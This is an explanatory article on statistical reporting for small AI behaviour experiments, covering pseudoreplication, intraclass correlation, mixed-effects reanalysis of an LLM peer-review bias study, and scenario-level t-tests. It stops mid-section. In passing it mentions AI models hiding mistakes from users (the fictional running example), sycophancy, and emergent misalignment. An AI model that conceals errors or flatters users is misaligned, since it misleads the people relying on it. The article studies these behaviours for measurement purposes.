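# Statistical reporting for small AI behaviour experiments: scenario-level t-tests, Cohen's d and false discovery rate correction

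## How a small AI behaviour experiment is built, with an example data set

A small AI behaviour experiment runs one or a few language models through a handful of written situations, many times each, to test whether a change in the prompt alters their behaviour. Researchers use this design to study questions such as how readily a model gives way to a user's opinion or how reliably it refuses a harmful request. Reports often rely on three statistics. A t-test compares an average difference with the uncertainty in that average. Cohen's d expresses the size of a difference in standard deviations. A false discovery rate correction raises p-values when a report contains many tests. All three depend on correctly counting the independent observations, which is easy to get wrong because researchers can collect thousands of answers from one model in an afternoon.

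### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks one token, usually by a pseudo-random draw. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

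$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the draw favours high scores. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "yes" comes up 73% of the time; at 0.5, 88%. At 0 the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. Each chosen token joins the text from which the model computes its next scores, so one different draw early on can lead to a different answer or, where the model operates software, a different action.

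Outputs often still vary at a temperature of 0, which should in principle make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model, asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the 1,000 responses gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The outputs vary because servers handle many users' requests in batches. The batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. How often this happens depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) puts it at about a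 quarter of outputs for gpt-4o-mini and under a tenth for llama3.1-8b.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where this works. If a behaviour depends on a single token, a model that shows it 60% of the time in one scenario would show it 100% of the time at temperature 0, and a model that shows it 40% of the time would never show it. In Miller's example, where the questions' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, cutting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the rates run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average also shifts, from 2/3 to 3/4, so the experiment is then measuring something else. It is better to keep the temperature of interest and repeat the prompt.

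A single answer can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on 876 harmful prompts, each run under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the model's decision to refuse or comply changed at least once. Some of those changes presumably came from the different temperatures and not from repetition alone, but an experimenter who ran each prompt once would have seen none of them.

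### Scenarios, conditions and trials

A scenario is one written situation put to a model. A condition is a version of the prompt or setting whose effect the experimenter wants to know. There are typically two conditions, a control and a treatment. A trial is one fresh sample of the model's behaviour in one scenario under one condition. With S scenarios, two conditions, and K trials per scenario and condition, each model produces 2 × S × K trials. These trials are nested within scenarios. Each scenario appears under both conditions, so the conditions can be compared within the same scenario.

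*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that give in to a user's stated view, uses these parts on a larger scale, with 240 short moral stories and eleven models. In one story, the narrator pours water over an open wound to clean it. The experimenters first sampled 21 answers to find a model's initial verdict, and in all 21 the model called the act acceptable. It gave the same verdict under the control wording, but answered that the act was wrong when the prompt included a fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion.

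The number of trials each scenario needs depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 wordings of the request and 100 trials of each. Differences between repeated trials of the same wording on the same model accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but 34% in the number of ideas.

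The running example is fictional and much smaller. It tests one model on 8 scenarios under 2 conditions, with 20 trials per scenario in each condition, for 320 trials in all. The behaviour is hiding a mistake from the user, and the treatment is one sentence added to the prompt.

| Scenario | Control, count of 20 | Treatment, count of 20 | Control rate | Treatment rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
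| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 25% | 70% | +45 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 5 | 18 | 19 | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 20% | 15% | −5 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | 5% | 45% | +40 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| All | 48 of 160 | 72 of 160 | 30% | 45% | +15 |

The rate of the behaviour rises from 30% to 45%, but the increase is uneven across scenarios. The eight differences add up to 120 percentage points, and scenarios 3 and 7 account for 85 of them. The rate falls slightly in scenario 6, and the behaviour never occurs in scenario 2.

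### The basic statistical terms

The mean is the ordinary average. Across the eight scenarios the mean control rate is 30%. The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

For the eight control rates it comes to 29.6 percentage points, which is large because the rates run from 0% to 90%.

The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary if the experimenter repeated the study with a new sample of scenarios. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent values. Here that is 29.6/√8, or 10.5 points. Adding more values shrinks the standard error, while the standard deviation settles near the real spread.

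A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With plenty of data, it extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With eight values, the usual multiplier is 2.36, which gives an interval from about 5% to 55% for the control rate, and even that is approximate when several rates are close to zero. Error bars on a chart can show either the standard error or the confidence interval, so readers should check which. Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that AI companies often draw error bars one standard error wide on each side. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat it as near certain.

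A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, in this case that the added sentence makes no difference to the average rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. If a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses, the p-value for the hypothesis that it is fair is 0.04, because a fair coin lands at least that far from 10 heads, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to common misreadings of this sort.

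By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* recommends treating p as a graded measure of how compatible the data are with the null hypothesis, with no sharp cutoff. A result near 0.05 is weak because an exact repeat of the study would have only about an even chance of reaching significance. A significant effect can also be too small to matter.

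Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other, once the quantity under study is fixed. Suppose the person tossing the coin made only four tosses, got three heads, and wrote each result down five times. The record would still show 15 heads in 20. But a fair coin gives a split of 3 to 1 or more lopsided in 62.5% of sets of four tosses, so the correct p-value is about 0.63, not 0.04. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements of the same unit as separate units.

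Trials within a scenario resemble one another. Someone who has seen 18 of the 20 control trials in scenario 5 can predict the other two fairly well. Treating all 160 control trials as independent gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/160), or 3.6 percentage points, about a third of the 10.5 points calculated from the scenario rates. Miller warns against pooling repeated trials this way when the questions are sampled from a larger set.

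In 1973 Herbert Clark described a similar problem in psycholinguistics, the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a few words or sentences and then draw conclusions about language in general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applies his point to a well-known test of mathematical reasoning, which contains 50 variants of each of 100 school problems, with new names and numbers. The original study reported that models consistently did worse on the variants. When Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and let each problem have its own level of difficulty, only 8 showed a significant change. The other 12 may still be affected, since a study can miss a real effect, but the result removes much of the support for a claim about models in general.

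### Four questions the data could answer

The right standard error depends on what the experimenter wants to know, because the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation, changes with the question.

**Does the added sentence change behaviour in this scenario?** In scenario 3, the count rose from 5 to 14. The scenario and model are fixed, so chance enters only through the sampling of answers, and the trial is the right unit of analysis. Running more trials can make the estimate as precise as needed. The result applies only to scenario 3, and an experimenter who picked that scenario because its count changed a lot must account for having looked at seven others.

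**Does it change behaviour across this set of scenarios?** This question covers only the eight scenarios, as it might if a company planned to use the model in just those eight situations. Random variation again comes only from the trials. Combining the sampling error within each scenario gives the 30% control rate a standard error of about 3 points.

**Does it change behaviour in scenarios of this kind?** Now the eight stand for a larger pool of situations that the experimenter could have written, and the scenario becomes the unit. The standard error of the same 30% is 10.5 points. Miller's formula for the variance of a mean shows where it comes from:

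$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{variance between scenarios} + (\text{average variance within a scenario})/K}{S}$$

Extra trials shrink only the part divided by K. That part is already small in the example, so even an unlimited number of trials would reduce the standard error only from 10.5 points to 10.1. Sixteen similar scenarios with 20 trials each would reduce it to about 7.4. The pooled standard error of 3.6 points is slightly too large for conclusions about this set of scenarios and far too small for conclusions about scenarios of this kind in general.

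Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build their method on the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The choice between them can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. The formula also assumes that the scenarios resemble a random draw from the pool, which no calculation can ensure. Eight situations that a researcher wrote because they seemed likely to provoke the behaviour may reflect only that researcher's guesses about what provokes it.

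**Does it change the behaviour of language models in general?** The example tests one model, so it provides only one observation on this question, no matter how many scenarios and trials it includes. Results from one model may not carry over to others. In the plastic-bottle experiment, Haase and colleagues traced 12% of the variance in originality to particular pairings of model and wording, meaning a wording that helped one model helped another less. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for researchers who use language models to grade learners' language, treats prompts, models and runs as separate sources of variation and works out how many of each a study needs.

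Experimenters usually face these choices after the results are in, when one version of the analysis looks better than another. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore asks researchers to fix the unit of analysis before collecting data and to limit their claims to the models, versions and dates they tested.

### How often AI evaluations use statistical tests

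Most published evaluations compare results without statistical tests, so they never choose a unit of analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models. The papers came from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts read and coded them. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

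That category is broad, since a paper could qualify by reporting error bars without a test, and the coders did not check whether the statistics were appropriate. The figure is also approximate. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it did not look specifically at small behaviour experiments, so the rate among those could be higher or lower. Researchers running small experiments have had little guidance. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found virtually no advice on which intervals, p-values or corrections to use with fewer than 100 test items.

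## A study of 225,000 model answers whose finding vanished on reanalysis

The wrong unit of analysis can turn a difference of less than one percentage point into a highly significant finding. In *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model*, von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, favours prestigious universities when it reviews medical research. They paired each of 30 paper abstracts with each of 30 university names, making 900 prompts. ChatGPT supplied the names, ten each for the top, middle and low tiers of medical research universities. The model then decided 250 times per prompt whether to accept the abstract, giving 225,000 answers.

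Each abstract corresponds to a scenario, each tier to a condition, and each answer to a trial. The design also has an extra layer that turns out to matter most, because ten different names represent each tier.

The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier name, 37.5% with a mid-tier name and 36.7% with a low-tier name. Medical researchers usually express such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections, which gives 0.623 for the top tier and 0.600 for the middle tier. The ratio between them is 1.04, where 1 would mean no difference.

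Von Wedel and colleagues used a test for a difference between proportions, which counts every answer as a separate observation. With 75,000 answers per tier, the gap of 0.9 points between the top and middle tiers has a standard error of 0.25 points, so it is 3.6 standard errors from zero and p is below 0.001. Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed the same answers with a method that accounts for the repetition, and the p-value rose to 0.27.

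### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists had met the same problem decades earlier. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, coined the term pseudoreplication for testing a treatment effect when the experimenter applied each treatment to only one unit, even if many samples came from it, or when the replicates were not independent.

In one of his examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake rot faster at a depth of one metre than at ten. The researcher sinks eight mesh bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and a month later measures how much leaf matter each bag has lost. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

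In another example, one half of a field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other half has 50. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, counts the beetles in sample squares in each half, and runs a t-test on the counts. With 3 squares per half, the false positive rate is 6%, close to the intended 5%. It rises to 16% with 30 squares, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300, because more squares make the test better at detecting the difference that existed before the spraying. If the researcher instead divides the field into small plots and picks at random which ones to spray, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Hurlbert recommends using this contrast in false positive rates to tell true replication from pseudoreplication.

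He also found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

The university names in the abstract study are like the two halves of the field. Suppose prestige had no effect on GPT-3.5's answers, but each name shifted them slightly, perhaps because of the city or the saint in it. One group of ten names would then average a little higher than the other by chance, and with enough answers per name, the gap would almost always be significant in the pooled test.

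### How 250 answers shrink to 1.45

Repeated answers to the same prompt add less information the more alike they are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this likeness as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Gallo and colleagues treated each pairing of an abstract with a university as a group and estimated an ICC of 0.69. An ICC of 0 means that answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and an ICC of 1 means that all answers to the same prompt are identical.

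The ICC leads to a formula for the loss of precision. Suppose each answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two answers from the same group have correlation $\rho$, which equals the ICC. The variance of the mean of K answers adds up K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the answers were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/K$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models. Dividing K by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

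For 250 answers to the same prompt and an ICC of 0.69, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.69, or 172.8, so the effective sample size is 250/172.8, or 1.45. The first ten answers give 1.39, and the other 240 add only 0.06. The effective sample size can't exceed 1/ICC, so even a million answers would give an effective sample size of 1.45.

The same calculation applies to the running example, where the ICC of the control trials is 0.37. With 20 trials per scenario, the design effect is about 8, so the 160 control trials carry as much information about scenarios of this kind as 20 independent trials. Multiplying the pooled standard error of 3.6 points by the square root of 8 gives about 10 points, close to the 10.5 points calculated from the scenario rates.

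High ICCs seem to be common when language models rate or judge things. Gallo and colleagues found an ICC of 0.73 in a second data set, where the wording of medical diagnosis prompts varied. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, a study of models that score clinical summaries, reports at least 0.88 over five runs for every model it tested. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, the median ICC for a single answer was 0.93, with models ranging from 0.53 (Phi-4-mini) to 0.96 (Qwen3-Next). But repeats can make a result look far more stable than it is. In that same audit, which also rephrased its prompts, the measured patterns had a correlation of 0.98 between odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats, but an average of only 0.53 between different wordings.

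However, an ICC depends on how varied the prompts are as well as on the model. If all 30 abstracts had been borderline cases that GPT-3.5 accepted about 40% of the time, the ICC would have been close to zero with the same model and the same randomness.

### The mixed-effects model

Gallo and colleagues replaced the pooled test with a mixed-effects logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by way of the log odds, and a mixed-effects version estimates the effect of a condition while allowing groups to vary. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that GPT-3.5 accepts abstract i under the name of university j, the regression is

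$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Top}_j + \beta_2\,\text{Low}_j + a_i + u_j$$

The constant $\beta_0$ is the log odds of acceptance for a typical abstract with a typical mid-tier name. $\text{Top}_j$ equals 1 for a top-tier university and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_1$ is the difference in log odds between a top-tier and a mid-tier name, and $e^{\beta_1}$ is the corresponding odds ratio. The coefficient $\beta_2$ compares the low tier with the middle tier in the same way. Statisticians call these coefficients fixed effects.

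The remaining two terms are random effects. $a_i$ is how much easier or harder abstract i is to get accepted than the typical abstract, and $u_j$ is how much university j differs from others in its tier. The regression assumes that each set of effects follows its own bell curve around zero, and it estimates how wide each curve is.

The width of the university curve changes the conclusion. If names within a tier differ from one another, two groups of ten names will differ somewhat by chance even when tier has no effect. In the regression, the gap between tiers counts as evidence of a tier effect only to the extent that it exceeds what chance would produce.

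| Comparison | Odds ratio with every answer independent | Odds ratio from the mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier against middle | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = 0.27 |
| Low tier against middle | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = 0.36 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The estimates move slightly away from 1, but the acceptance rates are unchanged, so this doesn't mean the effect grew. The mixed-effects odds ratio describes the change for a given abstract, while the pooled ratio describes the change in the average over all abstracts. Many abstracts have acceptance rates near 0% or 100%, where even a sizeable shift in odds barely changes the percentage, so the pooled ratio is closer to 1.

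### The original authors' reply

Gallo and two co-authors had first raised the objection in a letter to *JAMA*, which had published the study, and three of the original authors replied there. According to Gallo and colleagues' summary, the three proposed that repeated answers might count as independent samples because language models are so complex and random, and called for further work to establish a consensus.

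This is partly right. GPT-3.5 had no memory of earlier answers when it handled each request, and the random draws behind one answer didn't affect those behind the next. For a fixed prompt, the answers are therefore statistically independent. Someone who knew the model's true acceptance rate for a prompt would learn nothing about the 250th answer from the first 249.

But nobody knows the true rate, and it varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model accepts half of all prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two answers to the same prompt agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two answers to prompts drawn at random agree only 50% of the time. So although the answers are independent given the prompt, they are strongly correlated across the whole data set, with an ICC of 0.64. Complexity and randomness in the model don't remove this correlation. More randomness would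 lower the ICC by pulling the acceptance rates towards 50%, but the measured ICC here was 0.69.

As in the running example, whether the correlation matters depends on the claim. The original analysis is sound, and if anything slightly cautious, for the narrow claim that GPT-3.5 accepted these 30 abstracts more often under these ten top-tier names than under those ten mid-tier names. It doesn't show that the model favours top-tier universities, since that claim covers names the study never used. Gallo and colleagues compare the pooled analysis to treating one forgetful person's 250 answers to a question as the answers of 250 people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, likewise lists among the field's untested assumptions the idea that patterns in model responses carry the same weight as patterns in human data.

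### How well the reanalysis holds up

The pooled p-value was far too small for a claim about tiers in general. But the figure of 1.45 overstates the problem for the tier comparison, because every abstract appears under every university. If GPT-3.5 nearly always accepts a particular abstract, that abstract raises the acceptance rate of all three tiers equally and does not affect the differences between them.

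If 250 answers counted as only 1.45 independent answers in the tier comparison, then by a rough calculation the standard error of the 0.9-point gap would rise from 0.25 points to 3.3, and the p-value would be about 0.8. The p-value of 0.27 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.8 points. This means the effective sample size shrank by a factor of roughly 10, while the 1.45 figure implies a factor of more than 170.

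Nearly all of the ICC comes from differences between abstracts. Statisticians usually set the variance within groups in a logistic regression at π²/3, or about 3.3 on the log-odds scale. If Gallo and colleagues followed that convention, an ICC of 0.69 implies a variance between groups of about 7.3, and the confidence interval for the top-tier effect implies that universities within a tier contribute only about 0.02 of it. The 0.69 would then also be on the log-odds scale, whereas the design effect for an acceptance rate needs the ICC of the yes-or-no answers. That ICC would be nearer 0.5, so each set of 250 answers would carry as much information as about 2 independent answers, not 1.45.

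The uncertainty in the tier comparison comes largely from having just ten universities per tier. Tier is a property of the university, so the university is the unit that received the treatment. Didenko and colleagues cite the economist Alberto Abadie and co-authors, who argue that whether an analysis must allow for groups depends on how the study drew its sample and assigned its treatments, not just on correlation within groups. Hurlbert would have averaged the answers to one number per university and compared ten numbers with ten. He considered that approach less prone to error than more elaborate models and just as powerful.

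The pooled test assumed a standard error of 0.25 points. With a true standard error of about 0.8, it would show a significant difference between two groups of ten names more than half the time, even if prestige made no difference.

This also changes the advice for future studies. Gallo and colleagues calculated that allowing for the correlation cut the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, from 100% to 33%, and suggested that the study should have included more abstracts. But their calculation treats each tier's 300 prompts as if they used different abstracts, when the tiers shared the same ones. With shared abstracts, a difference of 5 points would be about six standard errors, so the study would almost certainly have detected it. Its power was low, about 20%, only for differences as small as the one it found. Raising that to the customary 80% would take around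 65 universities per tier, if the new names varied as much as the old ones, and adding abstracts would help much less.

The reanalysis is also less clearly negative than its two p-values suggest. Gallo and colleagues used the middle tier as the reference for every comparison, so they never compared the top tier with the low tier. That gap is 1.7 points, almost twice as large. Its standard error should be about the same, since each tier has ten universities, so the p-value would be close to 0.05. This is one of three possible comparisons, so the result shouldn't count for much, but it is the natural comparison for a study of whether prestige helps. The data provide weak evidence of a small bias and rule out a large one.

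The regression lacks two terms. Gallo and colleagues included effects for abstract and university to capture the correlation within each pairing, but the model only adds these effects together. If GPT-3.5 is especially ready to accept a heart study from a university known for cardiology, neither $a_i$ nor $u_j$ can represent that, and the regression treats the 250 answers that share this boost as independent evidence. A term for each pairing would fix this. The regression also assumes that a top-tier name shifts the log odds of every abstract by the same amount. Letting the shift vary between abstracts would probably widen the intervals a little, which matters for a comparison with a p-value so close to 0.05. Neither addition is likely to restore the original result.

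In a finding that gets little attention, the reanalysis showed that adding the university term to a regression that already had the abstract term greatly improved the fit (p < 0.001). The university names therefore seem to affect GPT-3.5's decisions, although the tiers don't explain how. The standard error implies that acceptance rates for universities in the same tier have a standard deviation of just under 2 percentage points, which is more than the gap between neighbouring tiers. Some of this variation may reflect particular combinations of name and abstract, because the regression has no pairing term. It may also have nothing to do with the universities themselves, since small changes in wording often shift a model's answers.

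### Counting rows or prompts in a 2026 paper

Researchers who know about pseudoreplication can still find it hard to use one unit of analysis throughout. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies why a language model trained on bad advice in one field starts to give harmful answers in others. One set of measurements has 195 rows, each containing a question, a harmful answer and a harmless one, and records how strongly the model prefers the harmful answer. The rows cover only 75 distinct questions. Nadaf declares the question to be the unit of inference, yet reports several results by row. When Nadaf restricted which parts of the model could change in training, the preference for harmful answers weakened, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033 by row and 0.052 by question. These values are nearly the same strength of evidence, but they fall on either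 side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The unit made a bigger difference in a test of whether the model's harmful tendency could be separated from its ability to write a villain. By row, the confidence interval fell within a range that Nadaf had fixed in advance as too small to matter, which would have supported a claim that any separation was negligible. By question, the interval extended beyond that range. Nadaf reports both versions and does not make the claim.

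## Six models giving advice on quitting smoking, and the t-test on scenario averages

The simplest protection against pseudoreplication is to average the repeated answers before running any test. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Question, Different Answers*, an audit of the advice that six commercial language models give on quitting smoking. They created 12 fictional users, ranging from a 16-year-old who had moved from vaping to cigarettes to a 68-year-old retired pharmacist. Each user asked the same four questions, which were about quitting in general, quitting with gummies, quitting with a necklace, and quitting while pregnant. Neither gummies nor necklaces are an approved method.

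Each of the 48 scenarios pairs a persona with a question. Every model answered each scenario five times with no extra instructions and five times with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) instructing it to give every user the same core medical facts. This produced 6 × 48 × 2 × 5 = 2,880 answers. A program searched them for set phrases and recorded, among other things, how many of seven kinds of fact each answer mentioned and whether it named a prescription drug.

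Without the system prompt, all six models named prescription drugs least often to the teenage personas. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. With the prompt, both rates were 83%. Some of the original gap may be medically appropriate, because US guidelines don't recommend these drugs for minors. The program also counted a drug name even when the answer warned against the drug.

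To test the effect of the prompt, Yousefi and colleagues averaged the five repeats of each scenario in each condition. This gave 48 pairs of averages per model, which they compared with a paired t-test. They also reported a paired Cohen's d, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Model | Change in facts mentioned, out of 7 | Paired d | Change in rate of naming drugs (points) | Paired d |
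|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +0.43 (0.21 to 0.66) | 0.53 | +24 (15 to 33) | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet | +1.41 (1.18 to 1.65) | 1.72 | +11 (3 to 20) | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.13 (−0.35 to 0.10) | −0.16 | +19 (9 to 28) | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 (0.40 to 1.12) | 0.59 | +40 (26 to 53) | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.95 (0.75 to 1.16) | 1.29 | +11 (−3 to 25) | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.88 (−1.10 to −0.65) | −1.08 | −10 (−24 to 3) | −0.21 |

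The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The audit's other two main measures are answer length and how often the answer sent the user to a doctor or other authority. Across all four measures, 21 of the 24 tests gave a p-value below 0.05.

### The test step by step

A scenario-level t-test on the running example starts from its eight differences: +5, 0, +45, +10, +5, −5, +40 and +20 percentage points. Their mean is 15 points and their standard deviation is 18.5. Dividing the standard deviation by √8 gives a standard error of 6.5 points, and t is the mean divided by the standard error:

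$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{S}} = \frac{15}{18.5/\sqrt{8}} = 2.29$$

With many scenarios, t would follow a bell curve if the null hypothesis were true, and a value of 2.29 would have a p-value of 0.022. But eight differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. When that estimate is too small, t is too large, so extreme values are more common than under the bell curve. The t distribution corrects for this. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are S − 1 = 7, because the eight deviations from the mean must add up to zero, so the first seven determine the last. With 7 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.056. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 30.5 points.

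The correction assumes that the differences are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. Eight values are too few to check the shape, though two large differences among several small ones give some reason to doubt that it is a bell curve.

A pooled test of the same data compares 72 of 160 trials with 48 of 160. It gives a standard error of 5.4 points, a z of 2.77 (the equivalent of t when the bell curve applies) and a p-value of 0.006. The 15-point increase is therefore clearly significant in the pooled test, but just misses the usual 0.05 threshold in the t-test on scenario averages. The t-test's larger standard error raises the p-value from 0.006 to 0.022, and the small number of scenarios raises it the rest of the way, to just above 0.05.

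Because paired d is the mean difference in units of $s_d$, t equals d√S. For the number of facts Claude Sonnet mentioned, t is 1.72 × √48, or 11.9. With 48 scenarios, any paired d above about 0.29 is significant, while with eight, d would have to exceed 0.84.

Other recent evaluations also average repeated runs before calculating statistics. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on epigenetic data analysis, gives each agent three attempts per task and computes its t-based intervals from the task averages. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) runs 175 programming tasks three times each and counts them as 175 observations rather than 525.

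### Where the standard error comes from

The spread of the eight differences has two sources. The added sentence may really have a stronger effect in some scenarios than in others, and each rate is also an estimate from only 20 trials. Suppose the model's true rates in scenario i are $p_i$ under control and $q_i$ under treatment, so that the true effect is $\delta_i = q_i - p_i$. The observed difference is $d_i = \delta_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the error from sampling a limited number of answers. A yes-or-no answer with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging K independent answers divides that by K. The error therefore has variance

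$$\text{Var}(e_i) = \frac{p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i)}{K}$$

Write $\tau^2$ for the variance of the true effect across scenarios and $\nu$ for the average of the numerator above. If the scenarios are independent draws from a larger pool, each observed difference has variance $\tau^2 + \nu/K$. The variance of their mean then has the same form as Miller's formula for a single condition:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2 + \nu/K}{S}$$

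In the example, the counts give an estimate of 0.303 for $\nu$, so with 20 trials the trial noise is 0.303/20 = 0.015. The observed differences have a variance of 0.034, which leaves 0.019 for $\tau^2$. The standard error is √(0.034/8) = 0.065, or 6.5 points. Unlimited trials would remove the trial noise and lower the standard error to √(0.019/8), about 0.049. The t-test doesn't require separate estimates of the two parts, because the standard deviation of the observed differences already includes both.

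Trial noise alone gives a standard error of √(0.015/8), or 4.4 points, so for a claim about only these eight scenarios, the increase is about 3.4 standard errors from zero. The experimenter has good evidence that the sentence raised the average rate in these eight scenarios, but only borderline evidence that it does so in scenarios of this kind generally.

### What happens with ten times as many trials

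Suppose the experimenter runs 200 trials per scenario in each condition and gets the same percentages. The pooled z rises from 2.77 to 8.8, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The scenario-level t stays at 2.29 because the eight scenario differences haven't changed.

A real experiment of that size wouldn't produce the same percentages. Some of the spread among the eight differences is trial noise, which would shrink, so the expected standard error would fall to about 5.1 points. Extra trials therefore make the scenario-level test more precise, but only up to a limit. The pooled test's standard error keeps shrinking as trials are added, as with the beetle counts in the sprayed field.

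Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, take this argument to the extreme case, where repeated runs give identical answers. They test whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has reduced its accuracy. Their basic test uses only the questions that one version answered correctly and the other did not, and checks whether the compressed version lost more of them than a fair coin would predict. If it lost six and gained four, the p-value is 0.38, which is no evidence of damage. If someone repeats the whole test ten times at temperature 0, gets the same answers each time and counts the runs together, there are 60 losses and 40 gains, and the p-value falls to 0.03. With a hundred runs, it falls below one in a billion. Their remedy is to average each question's runs first and then test the differences between the two versions' averages.

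Pooling can also make a confidence interval too wide, as it did for the control rate in the running example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems of the same kind. It was about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about those 99 problems alone, because pooling treated stable differences in difficulty as random noise.

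### Paired and unpaired tests

An unpaired t-test ignores the fact that each scenario appears in both conditions. It takes the standard error of each condition's mean and combines them:

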